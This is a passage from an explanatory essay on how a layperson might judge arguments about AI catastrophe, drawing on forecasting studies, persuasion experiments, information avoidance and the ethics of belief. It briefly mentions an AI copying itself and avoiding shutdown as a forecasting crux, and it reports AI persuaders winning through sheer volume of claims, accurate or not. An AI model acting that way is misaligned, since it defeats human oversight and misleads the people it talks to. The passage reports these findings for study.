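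The participants looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates as much as possible. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organization would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If so, the sceptics would worry more, and if not, the concerned group would worry less. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would on average shrink the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

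This isn't a sign that the participants had closed their minds, because at least half of each group named a question whose answer would noticeably change their own estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned person whose estimate is 25%. She gives some event a 20% chance. If it happens, her estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate rises to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, those two figures average 25%, as they should for anyone who expects to reason soundly. But the two groups tended to care about different questions, so an answer that changed one group's estimates often didn't change the other's. The concerned group wanted to know how research on controlling AI would go, while the sceptics wanted to see whether anyone would develop lethal new technologies or catch an AI seeking power.

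A low estimate didn't always mean indifference, either. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He presented his case for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections Kestin had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's anonymous answers to the same survey before and after the event.

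Survey respondents estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The instructions told them to "Assume that companies developing AI technology proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention." Their answers are therefore estimates of the risk without much outside intervention, not of the overall risk. Someone who expects governments to step in could give a high probability and still think a catastrophe unlikely.

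People answered by choosing one of seven ranges. The median answer moved from "40–60%" to "60–80%", or from 50% to 70% using the midpoints. With ranges this wide, the median can jump 20 points because a few people near the middle moved up. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people whose answers Kestin and Soares could match, 29 chose a higher range afterwards, 6 chose a lower one, and 54 didn't change.

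People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The last row rests on two people. One further person had heard nothing at all.

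Sound reasoning could produce most of this pattern, since a newcomer may learn much more from an argument than someone who already knows it. But newcomers and experts gave similar estimates before the event, and newcomers tended to give higher ones after it. If the newcomers had only caught up with what the experts already knew, one might expect their estimates to end up near the experts'. Some newcomers may therefore have overreacted, though the groups are small, and people who choose to study AI for years may differ from newcomers in other ways.

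The audience wasn't typical. Harvard advertised the talk mainly to its arts and sciences community and a bookshop's mailing list, and people chose to come to an event about a book with that title. Their starting median was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, without the instruction about companies. About 180 people attended, of whom 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second. Forty of those 129 didn't answer the second. If some of them left early because the talk bored or annoyed them, the matched group looks more persuadable than the whole audience was.

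Kestin and Soares also had no control group of similar people surveyed before and after a talk on something else, so they can't separate the effect of the arguments from the pressure to agree with a speaker in the room. The speaker was Soares, who was also an author of the study.

Confidence rose too, by 0.3 on a five-point scale for the audience as a whole and by 0.8 for those who had heard only a little before. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs and not just becoming confused. That seems right, but a persuasive speaker can make people more confident whether or not he is correct. An hour with a good advocate might move the history teacher by ten points or so and make her more confident, but she could infer little about the danger from either change.

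### Five minutes of reading

A better experiment would decide at random who meets which argument. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, did this on a small scale in a survey of 111 AI experts, most of them academic researchers. Each expert read one of four short passages, which took under five minutes:

- the AI researcher Stuart Russell's summary of the fear that people will fail to give AI the right goals;
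- a warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy that deals mostly with other technologies;
- a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher;
- a WIRED article about preventing misuse of AI, which didn't mention extinction and served as the baseline.

Before and after reading, the experts rated how far they agreed with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated." They became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Aschenbrenner's dramatic account had about the same effect as the WIRED article. The experts found Russell's passage the most convincing of the four, but it didn't change their views much either.

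This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Only 87 experts continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed had replied. Reading an excerpt for a few minutes is also a poor test of a long argument. Field's result suggests that experts aren't easily swayed by a frightening passage, but most of them, unlike the teacher, were already familiar with AI.

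### Looking things up

Nobody can yet say which of these people moved towards the truth, because nobody knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Researchers can check whether people move towards the truth when they judge news stories. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged whether popular recent articles were true. Six professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and the researchers treated their most common verdict as correct. They compared the judgements people made with and without searching online.

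Searching made people more likely to believe false articles in every experiment:

| Experiment | Rise in belief in false articles | Rise in belief in true articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Some people search, others don't | 5.7 points | 7.2 points |
| 2. The same people judge before and after searching | 7.1 points | 2.1 points* |
| 3. As 2, three to six months after publication | 6.6 points | 4.7 points |
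| 4. As 2, with articles about COVID-19 | 6.7 points | 3.0 points* |
| 5. As 1, with software recording Google results | 10.7 points | 15 points |

\* Too small to distinguish from chance.

In the first experiment, the share of false articles that people rated as true rose from about 30% to about 36%. In the second, 17.6% of those who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to "false".

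The recorded searches suggest that this happened because some people's search terms led them to unreliable news sites. About 9% of queries repeated the article's headline or web address. When the article was false, 77% of those queries brought up at least one unreliable news site, compared with 21% of other queries. One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Among searches containing "famine", 63% of those that also included "engineered" brought up an unreliable site and none of the others did, because reliable outlets didn't use the phrase. Belief in false articles rose among people who got at least a tenth of their results from unreliable news sites, but not among people who saw only very reliable ones. However, people chose their own search terms, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

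*COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* found the opposite effect. After searching the internet, 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible, with the average rating of the content falling from 2.2 to 1.9. The topic can't explain the difference, since Aslett and colleagues also found that searching increased belief in false articles about the pandemic. The viewers had given the videos low ratings before they searched, so they may have been looking for reasons to reject them.

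Unlike the Harvard surveys, these experiments do bear on truth. But they concern recent events, which a fact-checker can investigate, unlike a prediction about AI. The problem with search terms may still apply to predictions about AI. In Field's survey, 63% of AI experts had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the name. The phrase refers to the idea that almost any goal is easier to reach with more power, which Carlsmith's worry relies on. If the teacher finds the phrase in her friend's book and searches for it online, she will probably find mostly people who already take the idea seriously. Several pages will then seem to confirm what she read, though they may all draw on the same few writers.

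### Persuasion by weight of claims

She might ask a chatbot instead. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems can change people's minds when researchers instruct them to. People in the UK discussed a policy proposal by text, usually for about 15 minutes, without knowing whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Everyone rated their agreement with the proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

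The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the proposals they thought they could argue best, prepared for about eight paid hours and stood to win up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points more than the control chat did, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, reread their old conversations and see what the AI would have said in their place. They didn't clearly improve. When the researchers limited the AI to replies as short and slow as a debater's, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

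That result suggests the AI won mainly by saying more. At full speed it made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when the researchers held it back. Across all the groups of persuaders, human and AI, those who made more claims changed minds more. The accuracy of the claims didn't seem to matter, since accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equally large changes of mind. People who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think the other party had made things up, and they felt they had learned just as much from false claims as from true ones.

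Hackenburg and colleagues measured whether people were persuaded, not whether their opinions improved, and a fact-checker can't mark a position on a policy proposal as correct. Their results still matter for the teacher's question about how much it means that an argument convinces her. They cite other experiments in which AI talked people out of conspiracy theories and some in which it talked people into them. If a persuader can do either, the teacher's being convinced is very weak evidence that its argument is true, as in the rows of the earlier table where false arguments convince her almost as often as true ones.

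Most of the effect also wore off. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If fear of AI behaves like opinions about policy, much of the change at Harvard may have faded by the autumn. But this is a guess, because people probably hear about AI more often than about the policies in the experiment, and each reminder may bring the fear back.

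Someone reading a book can stop, go back and look for objections. Hackenburg and colleagues think that the long, rapid messages in these conversations may have left people too little time to do so. The AI systems were also following instructions to persuade. Someone who asks a chatbot for the best arguments on both sides is asking for something different, though she would still have trouble spotting false claims in the answer.

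### Who is left at the end

The friend who lent the teacher the book may tell her that everyone who has really studied the arguments accepts them. The economist Philip Trammell has explained in a blog post how this could be true even if the arguments were bad, though it would seem a strong reason to accept them.

Suppose a case for some claim comes in five rounds. Each new round answers the objections that people raised to the one before. In each round, 70% of listeners find the argument good enough to continue and the rest lose interest and leave, and these rates are the same whether the claim is true or false. A thousand people begin:

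| Round | Hear it | Accept it | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |
| 2 | 700 | 490 | 210 |
| 3 | 490 | 343 | 147 |
| 4 | 343 | 240 | 103 |
| 5 | 240 | 168 | 72 |

Of the 1,000 people who began, 168, or about 17%, accept every step. But of the 240 who heard all five rounds, 70% are believers, so an outsider who asks only people who know the whole case will find a large majority in favour. If all 1,000 had stayed to the end and judged each round at the same rates, 83% would have rejected at least one step.

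The believers will feel even more secure. Each person who left rejected a particular step, and most people who heard that step accepted it. So any doubter's objection will look to believers like a mistake that most informed people have already recognized. This can happen without believers deceiving anyone. An unusually weak early round or an unusually rude author can even reduce criticism of the later rounds, because the people most likely to find a flaw in them have already left.

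"Everyone who has studied it agrees" is therefore weak evidence. Suppose people judge a little better than in the table, so that 80% accept each round if the claim is true and 70% if it is false. Among those who heard all five rounds, 80% would believe a true claim and 70% a false one, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.14. Among those who began, 33% would end up believing a true claim and 17% a false one, a ratio of almost 2. The second comparison is much more informative, but it requires knowing how many people began, and hardly anyone counts them.

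### Filters and real learning

In medicine, too, the people who have studied the subject longest chose to study it and mostly agree with its main claims. But medical training differs in that it gives doctors abilities outsiders can check, such as curing infections, so we shouldn't attribute their belief in germs to doubters dropping out. A similar check for AI would be whether the people who have studied the arguments longest also predict AI progress better than others do. Researchers have begun to score such predictions.

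It also helps to follow people who would normally have left. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration are a rare example of people who stayed, for a median of 80 hours, even though the arguments didn't persuade them. They disprove the friend's claim as she stated it. But the organizers picked them for their scepticism, so their results can't show what share of ordinary people would be convinced by the end. To measure that, researchers would have to choose people at random, pay them to read the whole case and the best replies to it, and include everyone who started in the results.

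Another way is to ask when people formed their views. In Field's survey, experts who knew terms such as "instrumental convergence" were less likely to say that people overstate the risk, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). Field suggests that some experts may be sceptical because they don't know the research. That may be so, but worried people also have more reason to read about the danger, and about 9% of those surveyed worked on AI safety, a job that few people take unless they are already concerned. If most of them were as worried before they started reading as they are now, the reading can't explain the correlation.

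People who left can also say which step of the argument they stopped at. If most of them stopped at the same step, that step deserves a closer look. If they stopped at many different steps, the argument may have no single weak step but still depend on too many somewhat doubtful ones.

The same filter can work among sceptics. Kestin and Soares point out that AI researchers' risk estimates may be biased downwards, since people who fear a technology are less likely to make a career of building it. Suppose an AI company starts with 1,000 employees, half of them worried about catastrophe. Each year 20% of the worried employees and 5% of the others resign, the company hires nobody new, and nobody changes their mind. After five years about 164 worried employees and 387 others remain, so the worried share has fallen from 50% to 30%.

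Social ties can strengthen a filter on either side. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked what would change participants' estimates, one of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because people expect trusted colleagues to change their minds only for good reasons. Even so, when people take cues from one another, their opinions aren't independent.

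If the teacher's sister says that nobody at her software company takes the danger seriously, the teacher should treat this much like her friend's claim about the people who have studied it. When a worried researcher resigns, as Jacob Coxon did, the average level of worry among the remaining colleagues falls slightly.

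## Does avoiding frightening information help?

Suppose the history teacher doesn't care how many readers the book has convinced. She refuses to read it because she expects it to frighten her and keep her awake. Good's theorem can't show that she is wrong, because it applies only when learning the information has no drawback of its own, and distress is a drawback. But she gains by refusing only if the distress would outweigh the book's usefulness to her, and only if not reading it would spare her that distress.

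### When beliefs themselves hurt

Someone can dread an operation for weeks, and the dread is unpleasant even if the operation goes well. Standard decision theory leaves this out, because it treats beliefs as mattering only when they guide action. Caplin and Leahy (2001), in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, extended expected utility theory to include such feelings. In their model, what a person expects to happen later affects how well off she is now, so information can improve her choices and still leave her worse off.

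In *Information Avoidance* (2017), Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein review the research on people who refuse information for this kind of reason. They count someone as actively avoiding information only if she knows it is available and would avoid it even if it were free. The second condition is hard to observe because most information costs something. They see nothing inherently irrational in avoiding information that you expect to harm your well-being.

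A small example shows how much distress it takes to justify refusing to learn more. A harm has a 10% chance of happening and would lower the teacher's well-being by 40 units. A precaution would prevent the harm completely but lower her well-being by 5 units. If she learns nothing more, she should do nothing, because her expected loss is 4 units without the precaution and 5 with it.

Now suppose she can take a test that shows for certain whether the harm is coming. There is a one in ten chance that it is, in which case she takes the precaution and loses 5 units. Otherwise she loses nothing. Her expected result is −0.5, which is 3.5 better than before, so she should refuse the test only if she expects it to cause her more than 3.5 units of distress on average. If only bad news upsets her, that news would have to cause more than 35 units of distress, almost as much as the harm itself, which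 is hard to believe when she can still prevent the harm.

The result changes if the precaution works less well:

| Share of the harm prevented | Value of knowing | Distress from bad news that justifies refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 | More than 35 |
| 50% | 1.5 | More than 15 |
| 25% | 0.5 | More than 5 |
| 0% | 0 | Any |

In the last row, nothing she could do would help, so any distress makes refusing the better choice. But good news may also bring relief. If she is already losing 2 units to worry and good news would end it, she can expect 1.8 units of relief. Refusing would then be better only if bad news added more than 18 units of distress.

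People seem more willing to learn about a risk when they could act on it. In one experiment that Golman and colleagues describe, between 33% and 47% of people were willing to take a test for a genetic condition when no treatment existed, compared with between 80% and 93% when one did. Another study found that people who expected bad news to devastate them wanted to hear it less, unless they believed they could reduce the risk.

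### Why learning should hurt on average

The idea that information is bad for one's feelings is puzzling. As the teacher's credences showed earlier, a sound reasoner can't expect to become more convinced of a danger on average. If her distress were proportional to her credence, she couldn't expect to become more distressed either. A 10% chance of ten times her current worry, with a 90% chance of none, averages out to her current worry.

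Her distress may not be proportional to the risk, though. Suppose a 10% risk causes her only 1 unit of distress, because she can tell herself that it probably won't happen, while certainty would cause her 30. Learning the truth would then cause her 3 units on average, 2 more than not knowing. That is still less than the 3.5 units that the test was worth with a fully effective precaution.

This explanation predicts too much avoidance. If disappointment always hurt more than good news pleased, people would avoid all information they can't use, yet they read celebrity gossip and even pay for useless facts. Many such models also imply that a person who avoids information when she expects bad news will avoid it when she expects good news.

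Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues offer a better explanation, based on attention, in *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*. They propose that a belief affects people's feelings only to the extent that they are thinking about it, and that news makes them think about it more. They therefore predict that people will seek news on subjects they enjoy thinking about and avoid news on subjects they don't. In five online experiments with 2,361 participants, they offered people information they could not use, such as the answer to a riddle or their score on a test. People wanted their scores more when they expected good news. They were also more curious about a question that seemed important or that they had just encountered.

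The teacher can be fairly sure that she will think about AI more for a while after reading the book. If she goes from thinking about the danger for a minute a day to half an hour, she will feel worse even if her credence stays at 5%. The same theory implies that the extra attention will fade as she gets used to what she has learned. The theory also gives her a reason to read the book, because she may keep thinking about a question she has left unanswered.

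### How often people look away

Investors log in to their retirement accounts more often after the stock market has risen than after it has fallen, a pattern known as the ostrich effect. Those who did this in 2007 tended to do it again in 2008, when markets were very different. The pattern was even stronger for second and later logins on the same weekend, when the markets were closed and the account could show nothing new. This supports the idea that people manage their attention as well as their beliefs. Golman and colleagues add that looking away may sometimes help investors by keeping them from selling in a panic.

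Avoidance is also common in medicine, though far from universal. When researchers offered people tests for two herpes viruses, 5% gave up $10 to avoid the result for the milder virus and 16% did so for the more threatening one. In a survey of more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV, 18% of those who had taken a test never went back for the result. Of these, 23% (about 4% of everyone tested) said they were afraid of it. Even a small share matters, because people who don't know they are infected can miss treatment and infect others.

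The figures are much higher when people answer questions about the future in general. In a 2017 paper, the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Rocio Garcia-Retamero reported surveys of about 2,000 adults in Germany and Spain. Depending on the question, 85% to 90% said they would not want to know about future bad events, such as when their partner would die, and 40% to 70% would rather not know about good ones. Only about 1% wanted to know everything they were asked about.

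These people were imagining perfect knowledge of events that they mostly couldn't change, so their answers fit the last row of the table above. They are weaker evidence about warnings that someone could act on. Imagined choices can also differ from real ones. For example, interest in genetic tests is typically quite a bit higher when researchers ask about a hypothetical test than when they offer a real one.

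Avoiding information is most worrying when people do it more as their need for the information grows. Women whose breast cancer symptoms are getting worse wait longer to see a doctor than women whose symptoms are steady or disappearing. Attention and dread can explain this behaviour, but it is still dangerous because early treatment may be worth far more than a few weeks of less worry.

### Living as if the news were good

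Researchers can use Huntington's disease to study what people do with their lives when they choose not to know whether they will become ill. It is an incurable, inherited brain disease that usually appears between the ages of 30 and 50 and causes death about twenty years later. Anyone with an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it, and since 1993 people at risk have been able to find out for certain with a blood test.

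In *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) studied 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who were at risk of Huntington's disease and had not taken the genetic test for it when they joined. Only about 7% took the test over ten years. The laboratory fee was $200 to $300, so cost can't explain much of the low testing rate. At each visit, an examiner looked for signs of the disease, and participants estimated their own chance of carrying the gene. Even when examiners were at least 99% certain they saw signs of the disease, untested people put their chance at 52% on average, and 11% said they had no chance of carrying the gene.

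Untested people also made optimistic plans. People who knew they had the gene were more than twice as likely to retire as people who knew they didn't. Untested people retired at about the same rate as those who knew they didn't have it, although their rate should have fallen between the two if they had been hedging. In decisions about pregnancy, divorce, finances and recreation, even untested people whose symptoms implied a risk above 90% behaved like people who knew they were healthy.

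Oster and colleagues explain this with a model in which an untested person can believe what she likes about her health but has to plan accordingly. Taking the test ends that freedom. Being healthy with the right plan is worth 1 and being ill with the right plan is worth 0. Being ill after planning for health is worth −Ω, so Ω is the cost of the mistake. The weight δ is how much she values looking forward to a good future. If her true risk is p and the test costs C, then, as long as she would otherwise plan for health, the test is worth

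p × (Ω − δ) − C.

Suppose her risk is 50%, the harm from the mistake would be 0.6 and hope has a weight of 0.4. A free test is worth 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.1, so even a small fee or inconvenience may put her off. At a risk of 70% it is worth 0.14, which fits the finding that people test more often as symptoms appear. If hope has a weight of 0.6 or more, she should never take the test. In this model, people who refuse the test are acting rationally.

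One objection is that the disease itself may cause some of the optimism. *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease* (Klinowski and Paulsen, 2013) points out that the disease damages parts of the brain that people need to notice their own impairments. Patients who underestimate their own difficulties can still judge other people's accurately. In the testing study, people with the most visible symptoms were the most likely to report no risk at all, but under the model, such denial should never become more common as risk rises.

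This weakens the most striking results, since the people who seemed most deluded were also the most likely to be ill. Participants with few symptoms made a much smaller error, estimating their risk at about 40% on average when it was about 50%. The teacher has no brain disease, so she should expect her own wishful thinking to be closer to theirs. But even those participants planned as if they were healthy, and she might do something similar. If she declines the book and then lives as though its conclusion were false, she has in practice decided that it is false.

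In the model, people's choices also count as evidence of what is good for them. Someone who refuses the test because she values hope looks just like someone who refuses because she wrongly believes that bad news would ruin her life. To tell them apart, researchers have to study people who got the news.

### What happened to people who found out

Before the 1993 test for Huntington's, another method could raise or lower a person's estimated risk. In *The Psychological Consequences of Predictive Testing for Huntington's Disease* (1992), Wiggins, Whyte and colleagues measured distress, depression and well-being in 135 people in the Canadian testing programme, before testing and then 7 to 10 days, 6 months and 12 months after the results.

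| Result | People | Compared with before testing |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | 58 | Less distress at every follow-up |
| Higher risk | 37 | No significant change at any follow-up; distress and depression fell slightly over the year |
| No change in risk | 40 | Lower well-being at every follow-up |

After a year, people who got good news and people who got bad news were both less depressed and reported greater well-being than those whose risk had not changed. This suggests that people can adapt to bad news more easily than to not knowing. But 37 people is a small group, and someone could have done very badly without it showing in the average.

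A worldwide survey of centres that test for Huntington's disease, published in 1999, found that 44 of 4,527 people tested, just under 1%, had killed themselves, attempted suicide or entered a psychiatric hospital afterwards. Without a matched group of untested people, nobody can say how many of these events the results caused, since the disease itself raises the risk of suicide. *Psychosocial Impacts of Huntington's Disease on Individuals, Relatives and Family Systems* reports that testing can give people certainty and help them plan, but may also increase hopelessness or suicidal thoughts and can distress their partners.

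Waiting can also be distressing. According to *Psychological interventions for individuals affected by Huntington's disease*, people at risk often have higher levels of depression and anxiety, partly because they don't know whether they have the gene. NR Times' *Study sheds light on emotional toll of genetic testing for Huntington's* (2026) describes a synthesis of eight studies in which participants recalled fear and anticipatory grief before the test. Afterwards, many had a renewed sense of control over their lives.

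A serious limitation of all these follow-ups is that they can't show how people who avoid the test would have reacted to the result. Fewer than one in ten people at risk take it before they fall ill, and those who do have probably judged that they can cope with the answer. Some of those who refused may have been right to think they couldn't. The Canadian participants also received counselling before and after the test. The studies do show that even terrible news needn't lead to lasting misery in people who choose to hear it and have support.

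### Expecting more pain than comes

People deciding whether to look at frightening information have to predict how they will feel, and they often expect to feel worse than they do. In 1998 the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues reported that assistant professors expected to be much less happy for years if their university denied them a permanent post. Former assistant professors who had been turned down were about as happy as those who had succeeded. A year later, Sieff, Dawes and Loewenstein found that people awaiting HIV test results expected more distress five weeks after a positive result than people who had received one reported.

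Linda Levine and her colleagues argued in 2012 that the error looks larger than it is, because of how researchers ask the questions. Someone predicting her reaction thinks about how she will feel about the event, but when researchers later ask how she feels, she may answer about her life in general. When the questions were clearer, predictions were more accurate. So thinking about the book might upset the teacher, as she predicts, without spoiling her whole month.

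Such an error can reverse the decision in the first example. If the teacher expects bad news to cause her 45 units of distress, her expected distress is 4.5, more than the 3.5 the test is worth, so she refuses. If bad news would really cause her only 20, her expected distress is 2, and taking the test would have been the better choice. The error matters less when nothing can be done about the harm, because even 2 units of distress may be more than the test is worth.

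### A test result and an argument

The evidence on medical tests suggests that people cope well with knowing. A blood test can tell someone whether she has the Huntington's gene, and she can then begin to adjust. But after reading a book about a disputed danger from AI, the teacher still won't know whether the danger is real.

Suppose the harm again has a 10% chance of happening and costs 40, and a precaution that costs 5 prevents it. Reading a book has a one in three chance of raising her credence to 20% and a two in three chance of lowering it to 5%. She should take the precaution at 20% but not at 5%. Her expected result is

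⅓ × (−5) + ⅔ × (−2) = −3,

compared with −4 if she doesn't read. The book is therefore worth 1 unit and the test was worth 3.5, so much less distress is enough to justify refusing the book. If the precaution prevented only half the harm, it wouldn't be worth taking even at 20%, and the book would be worth nothing as a guide to this choice. Few private precautions against an AI catastrophe are likely to work even that well, though the book might still affect how she votes or what work she does.

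Unresolved uncertainty can also be harder to get used to than a certain bad outcome. "Happily hopeless" (Smith and colleagues, 2009) followed patients after surgery that gave them an artificial opening for the bowel. Golman and colleagues report that patients with a permanent opening became happier over six months, until they were as happy as the general population. Patients whose operation might one day be reversed started slightly happier but grew steadily less happy unless surgeons reversed it. The two groups may have differed medically, and none of these patients was avoiding information. Still, the pattern resembles the Canadian study, in which people whose risk stayed the same did worst.

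This evidence doesn't show that the teacher should leave the book closed. She already knows that informed people fear a catastrophe, so she will be uncertain whether or not she reads it, but reading could change the form her uncertainty takes. She may now be imagining every kind of disaster at once, and a clear account could narrow this to a few steps, some of which she finds doubtful. It could equally give her vivid scenes to lie awake over. Studies of genetic testing can't establish which will happen, because a test result gives people an answer without describing how events might unfold.

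She can improve her chances by deciding beforehand what she wants from the book. If she hopes to find out whether humanity will survive, she will be disappointed and may keep searching, as the content writer did. If she wants to know whether a history teacher should do anything differently, a few hours may be enough. Her earlier idea of asking her sister only this question looks even better once distress is taken into account, since the answer would give her most of the practical value and few of the frightening details.

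### Turning off the news

The teacher can avoid the book more easily than she can avoid headlines about it. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* for 2025, 40% of respondents across 48 countries and territories said they sometimes or often avoided the news, up from 29% in 2017. Their most common reason was that it put them in a bad mood.

A survey can't show whether avoiding the news makes people feel better, because people who already feel low may be more likely to avoid it. Experiments are more informative. In 2018 the economist Hunt Allcott and three colleagues paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the American midterm elections. Afterwards, the users who deactivated knew less about the news than those who had kept their accounts, and reported being slightly happier and more satisfied with their lives, by less than a tenth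 of a standard deviation. Missing the news may not have caused this, since they also saw fewer quarrels and holiday photographs and had about an hour more free time each day.

A benefit that small can't justify remaining ignorant of anything important, but much of the news about a slow and disputed danger contains little new information. When a researcher resigns from an AI company, the teacher learns from the first article that it happened and why. The next nine mostly repeat this, much as an investor's second login of the weekend shows the same balance, and each draws her attention back to the fear. She loses very little by skipping those nine. Avoiding the subject altogether is riskier, because she might miss the rare report she could act on, and because avoidance can keep fear going in people with anxiety disorders.

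## Is there a duty to look?

When the history teacher skips the news, any loss is mostly her own. *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), by the English mathematician William Clifford, describes a shipowner whose failure to look kills other people. He is about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. It wasn't very well built and has often needed repairs, and people have suggested to him that it may be unsafe. An overhaul would be expensive. He tells himself that the ship has survived many voyages, puts his trust in Providence and dismisses his suspicions about the builders, until he sincerely believes that it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

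Clifford accepts that the shipowner is sincere, but faults him for reaching his belief by stifling his doubts instead of investigating them. He then supposes that the ship was sound and made this voyage and many others safely. Clifford considers the owner just as guilty in that case, because he had the same evidence and treated it the same way, and only luck kept his passengers alive.

The owner might reply that believing in his ship did no harm and that his only fault was not having it inspected. Clifford agrees that the owner should have had it inspected however sure he felt. But he adds that someone who already holds a strong belief, or wants to, can't investigate it as fairly as someone who is in doubt.

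The same standard applies to people who raise alarms. In Clifford's second example, agitators on an island accuse members of a religious group of stealing children. A commission finds the accused innocent, and the agitators could easily have obtained the evidence that showed this. Clifford would blame the agitators even if a later inquiry had proved them right.

He concludes from these cases that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence." He condemns people who purposely avoid books that challenge their beliefs. To a busy man who has no time to study the arguments, he answers, "Then he should have no time to believe." So Clifford would let the teacher leave the book closed for lack of time, provided she stops believing its author is wrong.

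The Spectator objected in January 1877 that the shipowner was a poor illustration of the wickedness of credulity. Much of the horror in the story does come from his having passengers to protect and money to save, and few people who believe something carelessly are in that position.

### The risk of missing a truth

The American philosopher William James, in *The Will to Believe* (1896), replied that Clifford had treated two aims as one: believing truths and avoiding errors. A person who believes nothing makes no errors but also misses every truth. James compares Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound.

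A simple scoring rule, which is not James's own, shows how much depends on the balance between the two aims. Suppose that believing a truth is worth 1, believing a falsehood costs k, and having no belief is worth 0. Someone whose credence in a claim is p should then believe it only if

p − k(1 − p) > 0, or p > k/(1 + k).

If errors are as bad as truths are good, k is 1 and she should believe anything more likely than not. If errors are 19 times as bad, she should wait until she is more than 95% sure. No amount of evidence about the world can settle what k should be, which is why James thinks feeling has to play a part.

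James allows people to believe without sufficient evidence only when four conditions hold. The choice must be live, meaning that both possibilities seem real to the person. It must be forced, with no third option. It must be momentous, meaning that the opportunity is unique, the stakes are high and the decision can't be reversed later. His example of a momentous choice is an invitation to join a North Pole expedition. Finally, evidence must be unable to settle the question. Where these conditions fail, as he thinks they almost always do in science, he agrees that people should wait for the evidence.

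The teacher's choice is live, since she can imagine both that the danger is real and that it isn't. It is also forced, in one sense. Princeton University's *The Will to Believe*, a set of course notes on James, points out that any choice of the form "do X now or don't" is forced, because declining means choosing not to do X. But James's permission is about what to believe, and she doesn't have to choose between "there will be a catastrophe" and "there won't", since she can keep a credence of 5%. Her choice about the book also isn't momentous, however great the danger it describes, because she can read it next month.

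The last condition is the hardest for her to meet. The evidence hasn't settled whether AI will cause a catastrophe, but she can't know how close it comes until she, or someone she trusts, has examined it. James's permission to believe applies to people who have already found that the evidence can't settle the question. If it did apply to her, it would let a frightened person believe the worst as readily as a hopeful person could believe the best.

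James is more useful on the consequences of waiting. He observes that people who wait for the evidence before deciding about religion will meanwhile act more or less as if religion were false. Similarly, a government that waits for proof of a danger usually carries on as if the danger did not exist. Clifford would not object to acting sooner, since he says people often have a duty to act on probabilities even when the evidence doesn't justify belief.

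### Is it a failure of reason not to look?

Philosophers disagree about whether someone who doesn't look is irrational or at fault in some other way. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman defend evidentialism, the view that a belief is justified exactly when it fits the evidence the person has at the time. They admit that "Justified beliefs can result from epistemically irresponsible actions" (quoted in Matheson, *Evidentialism & Normative Expectations*). Feldman treats whether to gather more evidence as a moral or practical question. If nobody had ever raised a doubt about the ship, its owner might have been justified in thinking it safe but still morally wrong not to have it inspected.

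Richard Hall and Charles Johnson argued in 1998 that people have an epistemic duty, a duty they have as thinkers, to seek more evidence about anything they aren't certain of. They derived it from a more basic duty to believe truths. Flores and Woodard (2023), in *Epistemic norms on evidence-gathering*, also think such duties exist but find this version implausibly strong. It would require the teacher to read her friend's book and then look into everything else she is unsure about.

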